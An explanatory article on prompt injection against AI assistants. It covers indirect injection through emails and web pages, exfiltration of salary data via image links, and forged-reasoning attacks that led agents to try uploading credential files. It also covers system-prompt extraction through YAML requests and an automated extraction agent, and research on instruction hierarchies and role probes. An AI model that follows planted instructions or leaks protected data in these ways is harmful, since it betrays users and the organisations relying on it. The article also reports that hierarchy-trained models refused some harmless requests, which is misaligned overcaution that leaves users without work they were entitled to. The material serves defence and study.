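# Prompt injection against AI systems with system prompts and retrieval, and its use to extract sensitive information

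## How AI assistants read instructions and documents, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker supplies text that the model should only read, or should treat as a request with limited authority, but the model follows it as an instruction. The text can be a chat message, an email, a web page or a paragraph in a company document. The harm depends on the software. A translation tool may produce nonsense, while an assistant with access to private files may reveal them to someone who has no right to see them. Researchers first reported the problem in 2022, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned that it may never have a complete fix. The weakness comes from how the software assembles the text it sends to the model.

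### Tokens, roles and the context window

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that the software represents by a number. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model estimates P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

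That sequence is called the context window, a term people also use for the maximum length a model can handle. It is the model's only source of information about the current request. Everything else the model uses in a reply comes from its training, which can't have included an email that arrived this morning. If developers want the model to take account of their own rules, today's date or the contents of a file, their software has to add these to the sequence as text.

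A company might give its staff an assistant that uses internal documents and incoming email to answer questions, and that can display links and images in its replies. The developers have written a system prompt, a text that their software places before every conversation to set the assistant's task, rules and tone. One rule is that the assistant must not reveal salaries. An employee who asks about parental leave sees only a chat box and an answer, but the model receives the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, several passages from the staff handbook, perhaps two emails, and the question. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software sends all of this text again at every turn.

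To keep the parts of the context distinct, developers label each with a role, which marks it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. OpenAI (2025) documents one such scheme, the "harmony" format on which it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models. The format has five roles because OpenAI divides the system's part in two. A system message holds general settings such as the date, and a developer message holds what most people mean by the system prompt. When instructions conflict, the order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Reserved tokens mark where a message begins, where its header ends and its content starts, and where the message ends. Software converts the entire conversation into one list of numbers, in which each reserved token has its own number. Well-written software can therefore convert a typed imitation of a marker into ordinary characters,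 so that a user cannot create a false boundary just by typing one.

According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the role given by a label indicates whose words the model is reading, how it should take them and what kind of text should follow. The role also encodes privilege, so that a system prompt outranks a user's message and a tool's output should inform the model without commanding it. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. Although training makes a model likely to respect them, no separate component stops a passage under the tool label from steering the reply as an instruction would. Ye and colleagues found that models often infer the source of a text from its style rather than its label.

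### Retrieval and agents

A company's documents contain far more text than a context window can hold, and most of it is irrelevant to any given question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with this by finding passages relevant to the question and placing them in the context window before the model answers. The basic method is simple, and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls it "quite a simple trick" in his collection of posts, *Prompt injection* (2025).

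Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, typically of a few hundred words, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers called its embedding. This model is usually much smaller than the one that writes the answers, and it gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The passages and their embeddings make up the retrieval store.

When the employee asks about parental leave, the same embedding model converts the question into a list q, and the software compares q with the list d for each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they diverge. A passage about time off after the birth of a child can score well even if it shares almost no words with the question. The software inserts the few highest-scoring passages and the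 question into the context window, then calls the model.

This procedure only ranks passages. A keyword search can return nothing, but, as Willison points out, an embedding search always returns something, however poor the best match. The similarity score also does not show who wrote a passage or whether that person was authorized to instruct the assistant. Unless the developers add a check, the system adds a handbook page from the personnel department and an email from a stranger to the context window in the same way.

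So far the company's software has done the searching and the model has only written the answer. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as search, email or code execution, in a loop until a task is done. The model writes a tool call, which is text naming the tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool. In the harmony format, a reserved token at the end of the call signals the software to stop generating text and carry out the call. The software appends the result under the tool role and runs the model again on the whole sequence, including the call and the reasoning before it. If the company builds its assistant as an agent, a question about a supplier might lead it to search the mailbox, find a message that refers to a contract, look up the contract in the document store, and then reply. Because the model reads each result before choosing its next step, an email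 found in the first search can influence which files the assistant opens in the second.

An assistant of this kind can draw on several sources of sensitive information. The system prompt may contain business rules, names of internal systems or, if developers were careless, passwords. The retrieval store contains whatever someone loaded into it. If that included the personnel folder, one sentence in the system prompt may be all that prevents a curious employee from seeing the salary list. Connected accounts such as a mailbox or calendar add the employee's private material, which the assistant usually accesses with the employee's own permissions. The chat history holds everything the employee has typed or pasted so far, and some assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations, called a memory, that the software inserts into later ones. Some of this information is already in the context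 window when a conversation starts, and an agent can fetch much of the rest.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the injected text into the assistant. An employee of the example company might write a message to make the assistant ignore the rule on salaries. The employee is entitled to ask questions but has no authority to change the developers' rules, and the injection succeeds if the model acts as though the employee had that authority. The company is then the victim, and the stolen information appears on the employee's screen.

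In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the assistant will later read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The attacker does not need direct access to the assistant. For example, a supplier could email a query about an invoice and add a paragraph addressed to any AI system that processes the mail. When an employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's email, the model's context contains both the employee's request and the supplier's instructions, which the employee may never see.

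Stealing data this way also requires exfiltration, which means moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. A supplier who cannot see the employee's screen needs an outgoing channel, a way for the assistant's output to reach the outside world. The assistant's ability to display links and images can provide one, because a browser that loads an image contacts the server that hosts it.

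### Early reports

Preamble, an American AI security start-up, gave the first documented warning of prompt injection on 3 May 2022, when it wrote privately to OpenAI about a weakness in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was then selling to developers. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company discovered the weakness in tests that asked GPT-3 to classify pieces of text. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble sent more examples the next day, then kept its report confidential until 22 September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu of Preamble with that first report and Riley Goodside with making the weakness public.

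In a September 2022 demonstration, Goodside prompted GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation task and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that it must not follow them. GPT-3 output the taunt again.

A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. (A Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had used the words "prompt-injection attack" in May, but Willison's post popularized the term.) Willison pointed out that developers were already selling products that worked like Goodside's example, by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the customer typed. The same post showed that an injected sentence could make the model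 print its own instructions. A recruitment start-up had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts mentioning remote work, and within days users got it to repeat its instructions and post threats to overthrow the president.

All of this was direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by someone other than the user. They showed the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion systems and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. In one case, the Bing sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser read the page the user had open, and text that the page's author had made invisible to human visitors still affected the model. They also listed email, public code repositories and images as possible carriers, and warned that an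 injection could persist across sessions if it made the assistant copy it into memory. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text in such a system to running a stranger's code.

Greshake and colleagues showed that indirect injection puts honest users at risk from anyone who can send them an email. Before that, the main concern was direct injection, which companies could regard as a matter between themselves and users who misused their systems.

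### Jailbreaking and false information

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks, and Willison objects to the common practice of using the terms interchangeably. Jailbreaking tries to get past a model's safety training, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection targets an application that joins text the developer trusts to text from somebody else. By Willison's definition, an attack that doesn't depend on such joining is not prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* makes the same distinction between jailbreaks, which attack safety training that the model has regardless of the product it powers, and injection, which attacks the product's trust boundaries.

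A filter bought to stop jailbreaks may not stop prompt injection, because it has learned to look for requests with harmful content. A request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address has no harmful content, and thousands of employees make similar requests every day. It is an attack only because of who wrote it and where it appeared, so a filter that is given only the text has little basis for telling it from an ordinary request.

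Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Developers often put safety rules in the system prompt, as OpenAI did for image generation in ChatGPT, and a user who overrides such a rule has jailbroken the product through prompt injection. Ye and colleagues therefore count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's message imitates a more privileged role. Usage elsewhere remains unsettled. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how a discussion on X involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed its author's mind about the distinction.

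False information in a document is a different problem from prompt injection. If a staff handbook gives last year's figure for parental leave and the assistant repeats it, the answer is wrong, but the assistant has done its job of reporting the handbook's contents. A careful human clerk would have made the same mistake. Suppose instead that the handbook contains a sentence instructing AI systems to end every reply with a link to a certain website, and the assistant does so. The clerk would have found the sentence odd and carried on with the task, but here it has changed the assistant's task. Better sources and fact-checking help with factual errors but do little against injection, because planted text need not contain any false statements.

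### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A website that looks up a customer might send `select * from users where username = 'anna'`, and a careless programmer builds this command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between the two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early and add another command, such as one that deletes the table. The database cannot distinguish the programmer's text from the visitor's.

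The standard remedy for years has been the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes `select * from users where username = ?` and passes the visitor's text separately. The database then looks up the text as a username, even if it contains a command.

Willison at first hoped for a similar interface for language models, with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted "instruction" and "input" separately, and that text in the input could still override the instruction. Goodside tried wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks in a strict data format, much as programmers once tried to prevent SQL injection by escaping special characters, but another user soon found a way around it. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to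 beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but not this one. By April 2023 he considered the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of current models.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, issued official advice reflecting that doubt, titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It was written by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. The NCSC withholds most of its employees' surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

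David C argues that prompt injection may never be mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine carries out, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. The engine handles the two differently, and parameterised queries work because they enforce that difference. David C finds no such difference inside a language model, which predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whether they come from the developer's rules or a stranger's email. Developers can try to detect attacks, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark some of the text as data. In David C's account, all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

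Role labels resemble a parameterised query only at the interface, where the developer hands over the system prompt, the question and the tool results as separate items, and reserved tokens keep the boundaries from being forged. The software then turns everything into one sequence. Unlike a database, which cannot execute a value, a model can follow a sentence under the tool label, and only its training makes this less likely. OpenAI's documentation of the harmony format contains a harmless parallel. Developers can describe in the prompt the exact structure they want a reply to have, but the description only influences the model. To guarantee the structure, they must enforce it with separate software that restricts which tokens the model may produce.

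The NCSC's argument shows convincingly that language models lack the kind of guarantee available for SQL. It does not show how often attacks will succeed, since a model with no built-in separation between instructions and data might still learn to behave, nearly all of the time, as though it had one. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that a proper fix will never come. Either way, the practical worry is that developers who think of prompt injection as the new SQL injection will expect a product or coding rule to eliminate it, and will connect their systems to sensitive data on that assumption. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases and few had dealt with the risk, and that a decade of data leaks passed before safer defaults took hold.

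### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a deputy is a program that acts for others and has privileges they lack. It becomes a confused deputy when someone with few privileges gets it to use its own on their behalf, so the attacker doesn't have to break any access controls.

The company assistant fits the description closely. Suppose a supplier wants to see the salary list. The supplier cannot log in to the company's network but can send an email. The head of personnel asks the assistant to go through the day's messages, and the supplier's email contains instructions to look up the list and put figures from it in the address of an image. If the model complies, it searches the store with the head of personnel's permissions, finds the list, and writes a reply that includes the image. The browser then requests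 the image from the supplier's server, and the request contains the figures. Every access check works correctly, because the head of personnel is allowed to open the file.

Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check each request against the permissions of whoever made the request. This solves part of the problem. If the assistant searches only documents that the employee asking may open, a junior employee cannot get the salary list from it, because the list never enters the context window. The check does not stop the supplier, because the software would have to know that the request for the salary list came from the supplier and not from the head of personnel, and by then the model has merged text from both into a single tool call. This makes the deputy inherently confusable. David C concludes that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks,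 and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Borderline cases

The definitions above don't neatly fit every case, including one with no attacker. A developer had built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of a software tool Willison had written. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a gerbil with a keen interest in snacks. The documentation had nothing on the meaning of life, but the embedding search had to return something, and it returned release notes with a sample prompt in which a user asks a model to play a witty gerbil. The chatbot followed the sample. Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection, which seems right because text supplied for reading took effect as an instruction. It was not an attack, though, so a security team that counts attacks should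 leave it out. It does show that planted text needs no special technical form to work, since the chatbot followed an ordinary English sentence in an ordinary document.

Another case falls between direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website adds hidden instructions to any text that a visitor copies from it. The visitor pastes the text into a chatbot along with a question and does not notice the addition. The instructions arrive in the user's own message, as in direct injection, but the attack is better classified as indirect because someone else wrote them and the user is the victim. The case also shows a limit of role labels. The pasted text is correctly labelled as coming from the user, so a model that always followed the ranking of roles would give the hidden instructions the same authority as the user's own.

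The hardest cases to classify are those in which information has the effect of an instruction. Suppose a system prompt forbids the assistant to discuss salaries, and an email to the company falsely states that the board has published all salaries and that staff may now discuss them freely. The email contains no command, and an assistant that only reports its arrival has passed on a false statement. But if the assistant goes on to answer questions about salaries, the sender has overridden the rule, as a direct order would have done. Grammar therefore can't determine whether the email is an injection, which is one reason to define injection by what the context permits a given source to influence.

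In other cases, the user does want the assistant to follow instructions in a document. For example, a new employee may ask it to work through the onboarding checklist, which consists almost entirely of commands. An assistant that refused to act on any instruction in a retrieved document would be useless for this job. But the employee has authorized only the commands that the personnel department wrote. If an outsider has added one, the assistant has to treat it differently from the rest, even though the text may not show which one it is.

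## Why system prompts fail as a security boundary

A security boundary is a point that untrusted input cannot cross without permission, whatever the input contains. A system prompt cannot enforce its rules in this way. If the example company's document store checks permissions before it returns the salary list, the wording of a request makes no difference. A rule about salaries in the system prompt is only one more sentence in the context window. It makes a refusal more likely, but the outcome also depends on the model's training, the rest of the context and chance.

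### The instruction hierarchy

The main attempt to give system prompts more force is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles by authority that a model learns to follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI introduced it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers. The paper compared this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Its ranking put system messages first, user messages next and tool outputs last.

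To be useful, a model must follow some lower-ranked instructions. A car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks, but it should ignore or refuse an instruction to become a gardening adviser. To teach a model to follow acceptable instructions, Wallace and colleagues split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces under different roles. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. To teach it to ignore other instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing them. They treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore. They used a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, to write instructions to plant in search results.

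Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had only the general training. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. A system prompt that only explained the ranking worked much less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

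The operating system analogy fits the problem better than the remedy, because hardware blocks ordinary programs from performing privileged operations, while training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy only makes violations less likely.

### How current models learn the ranking

OpenAI now trains its models on a ranking that, as in the harmony format, has developer messages between system and user messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

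Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains any response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it does not.

Each role's instructions narrow the set of responses allowed by the roles above it. If the developer forbids salary figures and a user asks for one, no response can satisfy both, so the model should disregard the request. A request for an answer in French is compatible with the rule, so the model should answer in French.

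Applied literally, the formula fails to block some indirect injections. A supplier's email might tell the assistant to add a certain link to its reply. That instruction contradicts neither the system prompt nor the employee's question, so under the formula alone the model would add the link. The model also needs a rule that instructions in text from a tool carry no authority. Wallace and colleagues had trained a model to follow this rule for web pages.

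Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training favours those that score well. Each task has a simple high-priority rule. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of answering only yes or no. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, tries it on the current version, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. A short program then checks whether the response follows the rule, so the check doesn't rely on another model's judgement. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model cannot score well by refusing everything.

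Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that followed the higher-ranking rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed in about one case in eight. In conflicts between system and developer messages, the share did not improve from 86%. The model's general quality also fell slightly, with its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary chat dropping from 71% to 66%.

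OpenAI describes the intended ranking in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, but they can change defaults. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values and kept firm boundaries that it sets itself.

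Models also learn the ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model follows the system prompt in most recorded conversations, so training on them reinforces the prompt's authority. Security therefore requires the surrounding software to label text correctly. If a program pastes a stranger's email into the system prompt, hierarchy training makes the model more likely to follow any instructions in the email.

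### How often models obey

Testing a model on a single conflict between the system prompt and the user can be misleading. In an example from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt allows only English and the user demands a blog post only in French. The model writes a long passage in French before drifting into English. When the languages are swapped, so that the system prompt requires French, the model writes in French. Because it started in French both times, its compliance in the second case is weak evidence that the system prompt had any special authority.

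*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) controls for this problem. Its benchmark has 41 pairs of opposing instructions about language, format, tone and similar matters. Eight models receive each pair with one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and then with both in the user's message. The difference between the two success rates for the same instruction measures the effect of the system role itself. This effect varied enough across the eight models for the study to sort them into three groups.

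McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested obedience more broadly for the security company HiddenLayer. They ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, five times each. In some scenarios, the user contradicts the system prompt. In others, a tool returns text containing an instruction the user did not authorize. Programs judged the responses, with help from a language model when the judgment depended on a response's meaning. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

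| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool text |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

In scenarios without a conflict, the models succeeded 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than task difficulty. Grok's results show that a model can follow its system prompt when users contradict it and still be easy to redirect through a tool. The scenarios come from fixed templates, and no attacker adapts to the model, so the figures measure how models handle ordinary contradictions. A determined attacker may do better. Newer versions of the leading models have since appeared.

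How often models obey a system prompt depends on the kind of rule. They kept to limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. A developer can enforce that ban in every case by having the software run no tool calls.

Rules against disclosing information, such as the company's rule on salaries, held 82.0% of the time on average and 95.5% of the time for GPT 5.4. Even 95.5%, which would be excellent for a rule about tone, is poor for protecting a secret that someone wants, because that person can keep trying. If each attempt by a curious employee had an independent 4.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one request will probably resist a near copy, but the employee can learn from each failure.

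### How models represent roles

These tests do not show why models disobey. A model might identify a passage as tool output and follow it anyway, or it might process the passage as though the user had written it. To find out which, Ye and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, here the role, from a model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer of the model.

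Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of neutral web text, placing each one, unchanged, under the tags of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. (The reasoning role is for the working that many current models write before they reply.) Because the wording was identical, the probe could distinguish the five copies only by the effect of the tags. In real conversations, user tags normally surround text that also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn the style and ignore the tag. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe estimates P(user | hₜ), which Ye and colleagues call the token's Userness, and gives a similar score for each of the other roles.

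The next test applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% on the reasoning scale. With all the tags removed, it scored 83%. With the whole conversation inside user tags, it still scored 85%, and its Userness was only 2%. The probes had learned only the effect of tags, but they also responded to style, so tags and style must affect the hidden states in overlapping ways.

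For indirect injection, the important case is text that sounds like a user but appears inside a tool tag. Ye and colleagues tested this with 200 conversations on four models. Userness, the score for the user role, stayed between 76% and 88%, though it would have fallen to about zero if the tag determined the role. The score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. The tag did have some effect, since Userness in gpt-oss-20b was 99.7% under the correct tag and 87.6% under the tool tag. Ye and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say the boundary does not exist inside the model.

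For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, text at the start of the sequence scored close to 100% on the system scale even without a tag, and later text scored lower. A correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens into the sequence scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues also tested 160 conflicts between system and user instructions. The ratio of the system score to the user score, measured before the model replied, predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). This link is moderate, and Ye and colleagues have shown it in only one model.

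### Forged reasoning

If a model can assign a role to text based on its style, an attacker can write text that carries the authority of the model's own reasoning, which the model relies on most. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding imitations of the target model's reasoning that concluded the request was acceptable.

In one experiment, six OpenAI models, including three sizes of GPT-5, acted as agents with access to a command line and a file of login details. The user asked for a summary of a web page in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to send the file to an outside server. An attack counted as successful if the agent tried to send the file, even if the upload failed. Across 100 pages, the hidden instruction alone succeeded on 0 to 2% for five of the models and on 26% for gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers added forged reasoning, the attack succeeded on 56 to 70% of pages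 for all six.

Ye and colleagues used a standard set of 313 harmful chat requests to test what made the forgeries work. Forgeries with absurd arguments, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 63% for plausible ones, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. When another model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's average score on the reasoning scale fell from 79% to 29%. Replacing a single two-word phrase typical of that model's reasoning cut success from 61% to 42%.

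They also tested ordinary injections, without forged reasoning. They put the same data-theft instruction into 212 frames that implied different things about its source, and ran 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b. When they grouped the trials by the instruction's Userness, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

### Recognizing the source or recognizing the attack

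Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist planted text in two ways. With role perception, it represents a web page as tool output and does not follow instructions in it, however they are worded. With attack memorization, it has learned that a request to upload a file of passwords is a common trick. Role perception should also work against unfamiliar attacks, where memorization fails. Memorization also causes problems for honest users, because a model that treats every upload as suspicious will sometimes refuse one that its user wants.

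They conclude that current models rely on memorization. The agent experiment supports this, because models that resisted almost every ordinary injection followed the same command once it came with forged reasoning. But a model might ignore an instruction to upload a file simply because the instruction is irrelevant to summarizing a web page, without identifying its source or the trick. Training can also carry over to new attacks. Guo and colleagues' model improved against a held-out attack that inserts a fake system message, which is itself a form of role imitation. Guo and colleagues did not use role probes, so their training may have improved how the model represents roles, or it may have made the model more suspicious in general.

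### Is role confusion the cause?

Ye and colleagues call this effect role confusion and present it as the mechanism of prompt injection. They probed four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the rise from 2% to 70% comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. They also attacked GPT-5 and o4-mini but could not probe them, because OpenAI does not release their weights.

The rise is a correlation, and a frame that makes an instruction sound more like the user might also make it more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly address this with a regression that controls for the role each frame declares, in which a ten-percentage-point rise in Userness is associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the style and kept the argument the same. It shows that style causes forged reasoning to succeed,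 but it doesn't prove that style works through the representation the probes measure, since rewriting a passage changes much else in the hidden states.

A more direct test is to edit the hidden states and leave the text alone. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, did this mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. By "role" they mean whether a command is an instruction to carry out or data to process, regardless of its tag. They subtracted the average hidden state for data from the average for instructions and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction d. They then took pairs of prompts, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator, and transferred only the part of the hidden state that lies along d:

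h′ = h + (d · (hᴰ − h)) d

Here h is the hidden state in one prompt, hᴰ is the state in the other, and h′ is the edited state. In layers 18 to 22, this edit changed the choice of tool in 82 to 98% of 100 pairs. Transferring everything except that part changed the choice in only 4 to 7%.

Yu and colleagues found that the same direction did little against realistic attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injected instructions while using tools. In its tasks based on the messaging service Slack, attacks succeeded in 34.6% of runs, and editing along the general role direction left that rate almost unchanged. Editing along a direction they derived from successful and failed attacks on similar tasks reduced it to 21.2%. They also caution that an edit can steer a decision even if the unedited model does not use that direction to decide.

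Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The system score separated successful attacks from harmless text with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80, respectively. For failed attacks, the AUCs were lower, at 0.63 and 0.76, as role confusion would predict. But successful attacks were easier to detect by measuring how far the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, moved away from the trusted instruction. This measure had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.89.

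Role confusion is probably one cause of prompt injection, and a major one when the attacker imitates the model's reasoning, but the evidence does not show that it is the whole explanation. Even without a full explanation, relying on a system prompt for security is a problem because style affects which instructions a model follows, and attackers choose the style of what they write.

### What a system prompt is still good for

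System prompts work well for setting an assistant's task, tone and subject. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models stayed within permitted topics 97.1% of the time even when users pushed them to stray. A system prompt can also carry a safety policy. With one in place, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 6.6% for the original GPT-5 Mini and 0.7% for the version Guo and colleagues trained.

Careful wording helps models follow their system prompts. When McCauley and colleagues strengthened a rule and told the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance with the rule when users directly asked the model to break it rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about instructions in tool outputs raised average resistance to them from 63.4% to 76.2%. But the benefit varied greatly between models. The warning raised resistance from 31.0% to 88.9% in Grok 4.20 but only from 31.6% to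 35.2% in Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so developers need to test it on the model they use.

The example company could sensibly use its system prompt to tell the assistant to refer questions about pay to the personnel department. Most employees would get a polite and useful answer, and the document store's permissions would still protect the salary list from an unauthorized employee who bypassed the system prompt.

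## Whether a system prompt can be kept secret

Many developers want their system prompt to stay hidden. A persistent user can often learn its substance and sometimes its exact words, but any harm this does depends on what the prompt contains.

The system prompt is in the context window, so the model always has the text available to repeat. An instruction to keep it confidential is no more binding than the rule on salaries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) counts any unauthorized reconstruction as leakage, whether word for word or equivalent in meaning, and whether it comes from one reply or several.

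### Methods of extraction

The oldest way to extract a system prompt is to ask the model for it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2023 users obtained the system prompts of Snapchat's My AI and of Bing Chat, whose prompt contained the codename "Sydney". *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) credits a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues with showing that simple text queries could recover secret prompts from many models. It also describes Raccoon, a 2024 benchmark that sorts extraction requests into 14 types.

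Models now refuse many direct requests for their system prompts, but a user can ask for the same text in another form, such as a translation, a code or a configuration file. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested this with 46 system prompts that contained made-up secrets and had not leaked under direct questioning. When asked for the instructions in YAML, a common format for configuration files, GPT-4.1 Mini disclosed at least part of them in 95.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 60.9%. Requests for Morse code succeeded in under 9% of cases on both models. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the models treat the YAML request as a harmless formatting task. The seven models tested are mostly small or old, so the rates for today's leading models may be lower.

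Other attackers try to persuade the model over several turns. They may claim to be auditors, or get the model to share something trivial and then ask for a little more each time. Software can also search for attacks in place of a human. According to Nayan and colleagues, a 2024 method called PLeak finds effective queries on stand-in models and then uses them on the real target, and LeakAgent trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning.

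Some methods reconstruct the system prompt from the assistant's answers to ordinary questions, without asking for the prompt itself. A model that refuses every request for its instructions is still exposed to these methods because it answers ordinary questions.

### An agent that chooses its own strategy

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) combined persuasion and automated search in a single agent. The researchers began by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and it gave it to them. Its subagents, which it calls for narrower jobs, refused at first, but they revealed their prompts too when the researchers told Claude Code to use extraction strategies on them.

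The agent that Zheng and colleagues then built has 28 strategies, which the researchers wrote by hand. Half are single requests, and the other half are plans for a conversation of several turns. Before each attempt, the agent ranks the strategies by an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way to balance using what has worked against trying something new:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the success rate of strategy s, nₛ is how many times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c, which sets the weight on exploration, is √2. If, after ten attempts, one strategy has worked in two of five tries and another has failed in its only try, the first scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36 and the second scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15. The agent therefore tries the second again, because one failure is little evidence that a strategy doesn't work.

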